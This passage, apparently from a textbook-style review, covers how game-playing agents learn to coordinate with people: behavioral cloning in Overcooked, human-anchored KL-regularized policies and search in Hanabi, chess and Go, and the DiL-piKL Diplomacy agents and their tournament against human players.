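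The starting position made the most difference in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. From one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent and the proxy together outscored a pair of self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues suggest this happened because the proxy's role on that side of the kitchen is hard to learn by reinforcement learning, so a model copied from people did it better.

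### The same test with planners

Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that plan instead of learning, but only in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. One planner searches for a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks, takes its own first step, observes what its partner did and plans again. A pair of these planners outscored a pair of self-play agents. When paired with the proxy, the planner scored far below the gold standard for planning, largely because it expected its partner to move without delay, and people are much slower.

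A second planner is given a model of its partner and searches for the best response to it. It did well with the proxy when its model was the proxy itself, but much worse when its model was the clone, often scoring little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, Carroll and colleagues had made all the players deterministic, so each always took its most likely action. A planner with a slightly wrong model could then get stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game.

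The agent trained by reinforcement learning used the same kind of imperfect clone but handled its errors far better. One likely reason is that its training partner sampled actions from the clone's probabilities, so the agent could not rely on any single prediction being correct.

### The test with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or the best response to the clone. This between-subjects design prevented people from carrying over what they learned from one type of agent to another. Everyone played in all five kitchens, in the same order.

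In three of the five kitchens, people scored more points with the best response to the clone than with either of the other agents. In the other two, they scored about as many with it as with the better of those agents. It did best in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, where its teams also beat the average of two people playing together. This comparison slightly disadvantages the human pairs, because their scores come from the first 400 timesteps of longer games, so they had no reason to hurry to deliver a final soup by then.

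Carroll and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation within the groups would normally produce. After adjusting for the kitchen and the starting position, they found a significant effect of agent type, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In follow-up tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the best response to the clone outperformed self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

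These p-values are probably somewhat too small, because the test seems to treat games by the same person as independent. Sixty people could not give 224 residual degrees of freedom unless each game was counted separately, and somebody who is quick with the keys will do well in every kitchen. The results for single kitchens are also less firm than the overall effect. One peer reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' submission noted that only two kitchens had error bars that did not overlap. Another pointed out that players could improve with practice, since the kitchens came in a fixed order. This should not favor any of the agents, because all three groups had the same order, but it makes kitchens harder to compare with each other.

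Carroll and colleagues suspect that the results in each kitchen depended on the quality of both the clone and the reinforcement learning. The agent performed well where both were good. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, and the agent trained with it had little or no advantage.

Carroll and colleagues checked how well each model describes people by using it to predict the participants' actions in these games. The clone and the proxy did reasonably well, but the self-play and population-trained agents did poorly. The true difference is larger than the reported one, because they raised every predicted probability below 0.001 to that value to avoid numerical problems. This mostly helped the self-play and population-trained agents, which were confidently wrong most often.

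In Carroll and colleagues' informal observations, the agent trained with the clone also looked more flexible than the self-play agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used whichever pot was better at the time. In Coordination Ring, it took the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even if a person stood in its path, but when carrying onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

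The advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to people's ability to work around a self-play agent's habits. The clone cannot adapt in this way, so an agent that trains with it never learns to rely on a partner who does. The agents people played with also differed slightly from those in the simulation results, because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

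### The excluded games

All of these results with people exclude 41 games that Carroll and colleagues removed after looking through the recordings. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person didn't really try to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues guess that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would break. The removed games included 11 with self-play agents, 15 with population-trained agents and 15 with the best response to the clone. If each of the 60 people played each kitchen once, the 41 games are about one in seven.

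With the uncooperative games restored, the best response to the clone still beat population-based training (p < .01), but its advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06). The overall effect of agent type fell to F(2,250) = 4.10. The paper reports p < .01 for this effect, but the correct value is about .018. The residual degrees of freedom rise by only 26, so some of the 41 games, probably the broken ones, seem to have remained excluded.

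It is reasonable to exclude a person who isn't playing the game. But Carroll and colleagues decided whom to exclude by inspecting games after collecting the data, and they don't say whether the person inspecting a game knew which agent was in it. It can also be hard to tell somebody who is blocking the agent for fun from somebody who is stuck in a corridor with an agent that won't give way. The comparison with self-play, which matters most for the argument, depends on which people they excluded. A p-value of .06 is not evidence that the advantage is absent, and the order of the agents stayed much the same, but with so few participants the result needs replication.

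### Did the agent learn about people or just see more states?

The clone plays erratically, so training with it also exposes an agent to more unfamiliar states. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this exposure alone explained their results, because population-based training and planning should both cope with unfamiliar states, yet both did badly with the proxy.

The population-based agents are weak evidence because each population had only three agents, all with the same network design, and the algorithm kept replacing the worst with a near-copy of the best. Agents trained together this way can easily settle on one shared way of playing and see few states outside it.

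The planners provide better evidence that knowing the partner helps in its own right, at least in the two kitchens where the test was possible. The joint planner did badly with the proxy, but a planner given an exact model of the proxy did well. However, the proxy was deterministic, and in practice a designer would have only the clone. A planner given only the clone did worse than the planner that used no information about people.

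A direct test would replace the clone with a partner that is equally erratic but built without human data. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' submission thanks them for adding an experiment with a "noisy optimality condition", which presumably means a partner that plays well apart from random mistakes. That experiment would have come close to a direct test, but the published paper includes no such agent.

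Later work has made the rival explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2019. Gessler and colleagues greatly improved cross-play by adding states alone, although all the partners were other agents. Jha and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated kitchens and tested them with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, but didn't compare them with a best response to a clone. Their study therefore doesn't show whether varied kitchens can fully replace a model of people.

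There are also signs that the clone did not provide much variety. Gessler and colleagues found that some published agents, including one trained with the clone, stood in corners when a person had left plates on the counters. Knott and colleagues' clone-trained agents did better on the hand-written tests when their practice games started from states in recorded human play, which suggests that practice with a clone alone had left gaps in their training.

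Yet the extra states did not raise the agents' average reward with simulated humans they had not trained with. If variety were the only reason training with a clone helps, we might expect more variety to raise that reward too. But the simulated humans were clones and hand-designed planners, and real people may leave plates in places that these simulated humans would not.

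## Penalizing departures from human play

Besides providing a training partner, recordings of human play can shape the agent's own objective. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in a method called observationally augmented self-play. It adds a second term to the self-play objective, which grows as the agent gives the recorded actions a higher probability. For two players and a set *D* of recorded situations and actions, training tries to maximize

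$$J(\pi, \pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The second term is the negative of the behavioral cloning loss, weighted by λ. Through self-play, the agent can learn to cross a grid without crashing, so it needs recordings only to identify the group's convention, and a handful may be enough. This relies on the strong assumption that the group the agent will join already plays some equilibrium of the game.

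### Basins of attraction

Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who made the same choice. They take turns switching to whichever choice earns more points, and stay put if both earn the same. If three start with A, the other two switch and everybody ends up with A. If only two start with A, everybody ends up with B. The *basin of attraction* of "all A" is the set of starting points that lead to it.

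Suppose a newcomer wants to learn the convention of a group that plays A, but has seen only one member do so. If a simulation would otherwise start with two players choosing A, changing that member's starting choice from B to A makes three, and the simulation then correctly ends with the group playing A.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version of this for two players who take turns adopting a best response to each other. They first overwrite the starting policy with the observed action in each observed situation. This never shrinks the basin of the observed convention, and at least one possible observation enlarges it. The proof requires that the process always converges and that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best response never moves further from it. Driving roughly fits the second condition, since the more cars keep right, the better it is to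 keep right.

The theorem applies when the data change only the starting point. If a player must instead repeat the observed action forever, this can create an equilibrium that the original game didn't have. In the five-player game, for example, if one player must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them gains by switching.

But a neural network has no separate entry for each situation, so no one can change its starting actions in a few situations without affecting the others. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore keep the imitation term throughout training. Reducing λ to zero over time would remove the risk of new equilibria, but they fixed it at 1 in their experiments and saw no sign of this problem.

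### Learning a convention from a few observations

In the traffic game, where self-play agents settle on one side of the road, Lerer and Peysakhovich put a newly trained agent among nine that already shared a convention. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents in the original group, were enough for an agent trained with augmented self-play to learn the group's side. Behavioral cloning on the same observations did not produce a competent driver.

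Their second game has a speaker who knows which of three landmarks is the goal and a listener who has to go there. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols, so there are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. Cloning worked for the speaker, who only has to match three landmarks with three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, who must also learn to move around. Augmented self-play did well in both roles with relatively few observations.

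The third game is a version of the Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. Stepping on a plant earns an agent 1 point. Stepping on the stag earns both agents 5 points if they arrive together and nothing otherwise. Early in training, neither agent can rely on the other to reach the stag, so hunting earns little and both learn to gather plants. Ordinary self-play did not learn joint hunting in any run, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to alter the rewards to train a partner that hunts. Given a moderate number of observations of hunters, augmented self-play often learned to hunt under the original rewards. It then scored more with a hunting partner than two ordinary self-play agents that had trained together scored with each other.

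Recording both the situation and the action can be hard, since an observer may see that drivers keep left without knowing what each driver was looking at. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, supplement these full observations with recordings of actions alone. A second network learns to distinguish the recorded actions from the agent's, and the agent earns a bonus when the network mistakes its actions for recorded ones. In each of three test domains, at some number of full observations, this method worked as well as the older one did with about twice as many. The agent still needed some full observations. With none or only one in a speaker-and-listener game, it learned which messages the group uses but not when to use them.

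The partners in both papers were trained agents that followed one convention consistently. Recorded human games contain several conventions and many mistakes, so a few observations would probably be less informative about people than they were about these agents.

### Deriving the anchored policy

An imitation loss applies only in the recorded situations. A clone gives probabilities in every situation, so it can serve as an anchor policy wherever the agent ends up. Let $Q(a)$ be the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now, and let τ be the anchor policy. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

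$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau).$$

To find it, define $\pi^*(a) = \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}/Z$, where *Z* is the sum of $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\lambda \log Z \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*).$$

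The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value. If one action is worth λ points more than another, this multiplies its odds relative to the other by *e*, or about 2.7. λ is therefore measured in points, so a λ that is large in a game scored from 0 to 1 may be tiny in Hanabi.

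When λ is very large, all the factors are close to 1 and the agent plays like the clone. As λ approaches zero, the agent takes the most valuable action that the clone ever takes. If several actions tie for most valuable, the agent divides its choices among them in proportion to how often the clone takes them, however small λ is. The agent never takes an action to which the clone gives a probability of exactly zero, however valuable that action is.

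An agent that always takes its most probable action, instead of sampling, chooses

$$\arg\max_a \,\big[\,Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)\,\big].$$

Suppose a Hanabi player has three options. People choose them 80%, 19% and 1% of the time, and they lead to average final scores of 20, 20.5 and 21. Then the anchored policy depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Probabilities of the three actions | Average score | KL divergence from the anchor | Greedy choice |
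|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 20.11 | 0.00 | First |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.27, 0.02 | 20.16 | 0.03 | First |
| 0.25 | 0.29, 0.51, 0.20 | 20.45 | 0.80 | Second |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.11, 0.88 | 20.94 | 3.88 | Third |

The greedy choice switches from the third action to the second at λ ≈ 0.17 and to the first at λ ≈ 0.35. Between these values, the agent takes the second action, which captures half of the available gain and which people choose fairly often, though not most often.

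The values in this example are fixed, but in self-play they depend on what the partner does, and the anchor can then help select a convention. Suppose that, with the ten equal levers, people pull the fourth 19% of the time and each of the others 9%. Two copies of an agent start by imitating people, and each repeatedly recomputes its policy against the other's latest one. With λ = 0.05, the fourth lever's probability rises from 0.19 to 0.63 after one step and to almost 1 after two, so a slight human tendency becomes a firm convention. But a pair that starts on the seventh lever stays there, because the reward for matching far exceeds the penalty for departing from human play.

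With λ = 0.3, that pair moves from the seventh lever to the fourth, but then pulls the fourth only about 59% of the time. A strong anchor thus makes the choice of convention depend less on the starting point, but agents follow that convention less reliably.

Training methods for Hanabi build this formula into Q-learning, which estimates the values as the agent plays. Some Diplomacy agents draw λ from a distribution instead of fixing it.

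### The direction of the KL term

The penalty above, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$, is often called the reverse KL divergence and, as in the corridor example, mainly punishes actions that people rarely take. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi)$, is large when the agent rarely does what people often do. Two agents facing the same three options show the difference:

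| Agent's probabilities | Reverse | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The first agent nearly always takes the most common human action. Half the time, the second takes an action that people take 1% of the time. The reverse divergence is much larger for the second agent, and the forward divergence is somewhat larger for the first.

The direction of the penalty also changes the best policy. With a forward penalty, the solution is $\pi(a) = \lambda\tau(a)/(\alpha - Q(a))$, where the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0.1, the three probabilities are about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.88, compared with 0.00, 0.11 and 0.88 under the reverse penalty. Both agents take the unusual third action about equally often, but the agent with the forward penalty still takes the most common human action about 8% of the time, while the agent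 with the reverse penalty almost never takes it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's imitation term also penalizes the forward KL divergence, because the average cloning loss in a situation equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi)$ plus a constant.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) compared the forward and reverse penalties in chess. The anchor was a network trained on a search program's games instead of people's. Starting from that network, they trained by self-play for about two thousand steps. Without a penalty, the network's play collapsed onto a single opening line. With the reverse penalty, its play was about twice as concentrated as with the forward one, and it could no longer solve some of the hardest puzzles, which it still solved with the forward penalty. But the two versions were statistically tied in playing strength.

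For a teammate, the reverse direction seems more natural. A partner can usually cope with an agent that always picks the most common of several human habits, but may not understand an action that people almost never take. The forward direction makes more sense when the agent must keep trying many human options during training because it doesn't yet know which are good. Jacob and colleagues, who used both directions in different games, found that having some reasonable penalty mattered more than its exact form.

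### Search anchored to human play in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues apply the anchor during search, when the agent chooses a move. Their approach is known as piKL, after their algorithm for Diplomacy. They found that a moderate amount of search can make a clone both stronger and better at predicting human moves. This counters the worry that, when search is combined with human data, each gain in strength makes the moves less human.

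In chess they began with the Maia networks, which are clones of players in narrow rating bands. Each had trained on roughly 10 million games from the online server Lichess. In Go they trained their own clone on about 73,000 professional games. They then used each clone to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by repeatedly following promising lines of play. At each position it tries the move with the highest value of

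$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1},$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move and $N(s)$ is the total for the position. The second part is a bonus that favors moves people like and that the search has seldom tried. The final policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the visits. This approximately maximizes the expected value minus a forward KL penalty. (Jacob and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign, which must be a slip, because it would reward leaving the anchor.) A large *c* keeps the search close to the clone.

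The table shows how often each version's top-ranked move matched the human player's move, and how often the version with search beat the clone playing without search. The chess results are for Maia1900, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999.

| Setting | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: games won against the clone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: games won against the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
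| Clone alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| *c* = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| *c* = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| *c* = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| *c* = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| *c* = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Search used only 50 simulated lines per move. As *c* falls, the agent keeps getting stronger, but its accuracy rises and then falls below the clone's. The improvements in accuracy are small, though well outside the standard error of about 0.1 points. Jacob and colleagues also scored the whole set of predicted probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, and moderate search improved this loss too, from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900.

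A likely explanation is that people look ahead, while a clone does not do so explicitly. The gain in accuracy was 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. It also tended to be larger in slower games, where players have more time to think. For Maia1900 it was 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move, though the second figure comes from few games.

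Strength alone does not make an agent human-like. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, predicted only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves in three versions that ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level. Earlier chess researchers had also found that tree search with a standard engine's settings made Maia's predictions considerably worse. The benefit of search therefore depends on tuning the penalty for departing from human play.

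Models have since become better at predicting human moves, and search still helps predict those of the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used a chess engine to evaluate the sixteen moves that the newer Maia-3 rated most likely, then trained a small network to adjust their probabilities to match human choices. In fast games by players rated above 3000, prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was largest in positions where Maia-3's top-rated move was a tactical mistake that the human player avoided, which suggests that the players had avoided it by calculating ahead.

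For players rated below 2800, the gain was under 1% on the measure Carlson used. But Carlson ran the engine only on the slower games for players rated 2500 to 2800, which made up about 6% of the data, and didn't run it at all for players rated below 2500. The small gain therefore isn't evidence that search is useless below 2800.

### Hanabi

A Hanabi player cannot see their own cards, so ordinary tree search does not work. In an appendix, Jacob and colleagues adapt the SPARTA method. A network estimates which hands the player might be holding. For each legal action, the program samples many of these hands, plays the game out with the clone making all later moves for both players, and averages the final scores. Each decision takes 10,000 simulated games in total. The averages are the values $Q(a)$, and the agent samples its action with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

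They tested predictions on 4,000 human games. They also had each agent play with a copy of itself, with both players sampling actions from their policies.

| Agent | Human moves predicted | Score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Search without an anchor (λ = 0) | 25.3% | 20.23 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 |

At λ = 10, the agent predicted human moves at least as well as the clone, though any improvement was too small to be sure of. It scored 15.23, close to the human average of 15.88.

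With an anchor this strong, search mostly prevents disasters. If one action is worth half a point more than another, search raises its odds by only 5%, so the agent's ordinary habits hardly change. But search cuts the odds of a careless play that would lose the team's last life, and with it 18 points, by more than 80%. Jacob and colleagues saw this in the games too. The clone made many blunders, and the anchored agent avoided many of them while using the same human-like signals.

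Comparing against the clone's score of 8.81 exaggerates the benefit, however, because much of the clone's weakness comes from occasionally sampling a terrible action. A clone that always takes its most likely action scored 19.72, and the λ = 10 agent scored 21.98 when it played the same way, which is still a clear improvement but one of about 2 points instead of 6.

The anchor also helped the two players predict each other. Each player assumes during search that its partner plays like the clone, which is false when the partner is searching too. Without an anchor, two searching players scored slightly lower than a pair in which only one searched (20.23 against 20.56). At λ = 0.5, two searching players scored higher (23.11 against 21.16), because the anchor kept both close enough to the clone that their assumption about each other did little harm.

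### What the convergence theorems establish

Because Diplomacy players move simultaneously, each one's best orders depend on everyone else's. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, simulates the same turn many times. In each round, every player samples an action, then computes how well each of their own options would have done against the others' choices. After many rounds, a player's policy is roughly proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{\bar{Q}(a)/\lambda}$, where $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the action's average value so far. The algorithm returns the average of the policies from all rounds. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL-hedge could match the clone's accuracy at predicting human moves while playing considerably better.

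One theorem, which holds for any number of players and any mix of shared and opposed interests, limits how far the result can be from human play. In the long run,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{\pi} \parallel \tau) \le \frac{D}{\lambda},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average policy and *D* is an upper bound on the rewards. The guarantee is loose in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which would allow an agent to always take an action that people choose once in 22,000 cases.

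The average policies also converge to an equilibrium of the game in which each player's payoff includes the penalty. At that equilibrium, neither player could gain more in the original game by changing only their own policy than λ times the logarithm of 1/τ for the rarest human action, using the larger of the two players' values. The proof applies only to two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover seven-player Diplomacy or teamwork in Hanabi and Overcooked. In a cooperative game, reaching an equilibrium also wouldn't be enough to coordinate with people. For example, with ten levers and a weak anchor, always choosing the seventh lever is an equilibrium even though people prefer the fourth.

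### Predicting moves and being a good partner

The two Hanabi clones make the same best guess about every human move, so both are 63.6% accurate. But when each plays with a copy of itself, the first scores 8.81 and the second scores 19.72, only because the second never samples an unlikely action. Accuracy counts every move equally, even though one misread hint can lose a Hanabi team all its points.

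The prediction tests also use positions from games that people played with each other. An agent's own moves can lead to positions that are rare in those games. The clone has little training data for these positions, so it may be a poor anchor there.

Chess and Go provide even less evidence about teamwork, because a move can work even if the opponent doesn't understand it. The results in these games show that an agent can become much stronger without becoming less human-like, which is useful for a teammate but not enough to make the agent one. Jacob and colleagues didn't test any of these agents with people, and their Hanabi scores all come from agents paired with copies of themselves or with the clone that served as their anchor.

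## Human-anchored self-play in Diplomacy

An attack in Diplomacy often needs support from another player's army. Suppose France and Germany each have an army next to Belgium and want to drive out the player who holds it. One has to attack while the other orders its army to support that attack. If both attack, they block each other, and if both order support, neither army moves. Either country could lead the attack, but the players have to settle on the same choice without talking. They are also rivals for the same supply centers. An agent can therefore make excellent plans that no other player supports, or play so predictably that its neighbors easily take its centers.

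### DORA, an agent without human data

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built an agent called DORA that learns from self-play alone. One of its neural networks estimates each player's final score from a position, and another proposes plausible sets of orders. On each turn, DORA takes up to 50 proposals per player and looks for an approximate equilibrium among them by simulating the turn many times and shifting each player toward the orders that would have done better. It then trains the first network to predict the scores expected at that equilibrium, and the second to propose the orders that players choose there.

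The proposals can miss good orders. In one position, only two of Austria's roughly four million options would have dislodged a French army next to its supply centers. DORA therefore also takes a promising set of orders, changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and keeps the change if it does better.

DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but no third player to ally with. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one on the site webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the side that players consider harder. After a correction for luck in DORA's random choices, its average score was 78%.

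The results were different in the seven-player game, where the main opponent was SearchBot, an earlier agent that adds one turn of lookahead to networks trained on human games. With seven players, an average score is 14.3%.

| One agent | Among six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
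| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA plays well when the other six players follow the same conventions, but an agent that joins six DORAs without sharing those conventions does very badly, even if it is a separately trained DORA. This is the same cross-play failure as in the lever game, in a much larger game. When Bakhtin and colleagues instead started training from networks that had learned from human games, their best agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. The starting point of training therefore strongly affects which equilibrium it reaches.

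### DiL-piKL, step by step

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced DORA's equilibrium search with one anchored to human play. They extended piKL-hedge, the search that Jacob and colleagues had built around a single fixed λ, by drawing λ from a distribution. The new algorithm is DiL-piKL, short for "distributional lambda piKL". When the agent has to choose its orders, it works like this:

1. The proposal network suggests up to 30 likely sets of orders for each of the seven players.
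2. Each player draws a λ at random. On most turns, the options are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, all equally likely.
3. Each player adopts the policy $\pi(a) \propto \exp\{(Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a))/(\kappa + \lambda)\}$. Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of orders *a* in the rounds so far, τ is the human anchor policy, and κ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds go on.
4. Each player samples orders from that policy. As in piKL-hedge, the program updates the average values and returns to step 2.

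As κ approaches zero, step 3 becomes the ordinary anchored policy. The new part is the random λ, which lets the search allow for players who sometimes make very costly mistakes. Suppose a player can choose between A and B, and people choose A only 10% of the time although it is better. With κ at zero, the simulated player chooses A this often:

| λ | A is worth 2 percentage points more | A is worth 20 percentage points more |
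|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.001 or 0.0001 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Average over the four values | 64% | 86% |

If λ were fixed at 0.01, the search would give the 20-point blunder almost no probability. The mixture gives it a probability of about 14%, because a quarter of the simulated players follow human habit closely. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the mixture worked better than a single λ.

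### The λ the agent assumes and the λ it plays

During the search, the agent's own country draws its λ from the same distribution as every other country. When the search ends, the agent plays the policy for the lowest value, 0.0001, which ties it only weakly to human play. The simulated players don't know the agent will do this, so they respond to it as they would to an ordinary player. If they knew its real λ, they would adapt to a style that actual people don't expect.

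Extreme settings of the modeled and played λ produce the clone, an equilibrium of the game without regularization, or a best response to the clone. DORA is roughly the equilibrium, and Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot, a best response to the clone, for comparison. Their human-regularized agents fall between these extremes, so they should rely less than BRBot on blunders that the clone makes but a person would avoid.

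At λ = 0.0001, the penalty on the agent's own orders is tiny. The agent prefers orders that people choose a thousand times less often than the alternative if they are worth about 0.07 percentage points more. Human play therefore affects the agent mostly through its model of the other players and what its networks learned in training. On the first turn, however, the agent plays with λ = 0.01, which raises that threshold to about 7 points, so its openings are more varied and look more like people's.

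### What the no-regret theorem promises

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that DiL-piKL is a *no-regret* algorithm. A simulated player's score is its total payoff over all rounds, minus the penalties for leaving the anchor. Its regret is how much higher the best single policy would have scored against the same moves by the other players. For any fixed λ above zero, total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks toward zero. This holds for any number of players, whatever the others do.

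The bound is loose at the number of rounds used in practice. Training runs 256 rounds with up to 50 options per player. Even with the most favorable settings, the theorem then allows an average regret of more than 0.1, while an average player scores only 0.143 in a whole game. The search's actual regret is probably much lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

It also compares the player's reward only with what it could have earned against simulated opponents. If the clone mispredicts how people respond to an offer of support, the agent can have almost no regret in simulation and still lose its ally. As with piKL-hedge, the proof that play converges to an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

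### Training the networks

RL-DiL-piKL is DORA's training loop with DiL-piKL as the search and human play as the starting point. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate the orders that the better-rated half of players gave in about 46,000 online games. They initialized both networks with this policy's weights and kept a separate, fixed copy of it as the anchor policy throughout training.

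The networks then learn from self-play. On each turn, DiL-piKL computes a policy for every player, and the value network learns to predict the expected scores. The proposal network learns to predict the policy of a player with a randomly drawn λ, and such players choose the orders that continue the game. Training games therefore reach positions that arise from human-like play as well as from very strong play.

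The value network estimates how a position will turn out if players continue in a human way but blunder less than the clone. This matters for a stalemate line, a row of units that can hold out indefinitely if the defender gives exactly the right orders. An agent that modeled the defender as making the clone's mistakes would predict that such a line was about to collapse.

Bakhtin and colleagues named the finished agent Diplodocus and trained two versions of it. They trained Diplodocus-Low with λ at 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with λ at 0.01 or 0.1. During play, both versions use the settings described above.

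### Starting from a clone is not enough

In the 2021 experiments, agents trained by the simpler method of starting self-play from the clone, without any anchor, got worse with longer training. The best agent of this kind scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000, even though Bakhtin and colleagues had limited the drift by always taking the proposals in its training games from the clone. A version that updated those proposals scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

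In the 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues tested the anchor more directly by tracking several agents during training. They gave every agent the same search at test time, so only the networks differed. They measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, another search agent built on human data. They also measured how often each network's top choice matched the human player's orders in about 630 games that the clone had not trained on.

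Both DORA and the agent that started from the clone without an anchor drifted away from human play during training, and they did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both measures. Diplodocus-High improved its score substantially while still predicting human orders well. A constant pull toward the clone kept self-play near human conventions, which starting from the clone alone did not do.

DiL-piKL search produced a large gain only when the networks had also trained with it. When Bakhtin and colleagues added the search to networks that had only imitated people, scores in a mixed population of agents barely changed. In the same population, the two Diplodocus agents, which had trained with DiL-piKL, scored 28% and 29%, compared with 15% for the agent without an anchor and 20% for the version with clone proposals. However, five of the eight baseline agents also searched with DiL-piKL, which may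 have favored Diplodocus.

Anchored search can also supply training data for other kinds of model. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used piKL-hedge to evaluate sets of orders and fine-tuned a language model on the results. The model scored 23.0% in a population of five agents, ahead of 20.8% for the strongest earlier agent, but they tested it only against other programs.

### The tournament

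Bakhtin and colleagues then organized 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one, because they might have ganged up on it if they had known. They earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to collude. Four agents played 50 games each.

The table gives average scores with one standard error. The Elo rating adjusts for opponents' strength and for the country each participant played. Ranks are among the 43 participants with at least five games.

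| Agent | Score among other agents | Score among people | Elo | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

Among the 48 participants who played more than two games (44 people and four agents), the two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores. Two other people averaged more, at 35% and 29%, but one played two games and the other played one. The person ranked second by Elo averaged 25% ± 6% over 13 games. Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, which left 73% for the six people in its games, or about 12% each.

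The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, nearly three times its standard error of 5, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is 4 points with a standard error of nearly 6, which is weak evidence on its own. Nor do the results establish that Diplodocus beats the best people. One person played 57 games and averaged 22% ± 3%, which is only one standard error below Diplodocus-High. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group. (A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned, though it isn't clear whom this would have helped.)

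The tournament also had no agent that started from the clone and trained without an anchor, so it can't separate the anchor's effect from that of the human data. An agent built on human data did much better with people than one built without it, but the evidence for the anchor itself comes from games among programs.

### What expert players made of the agents

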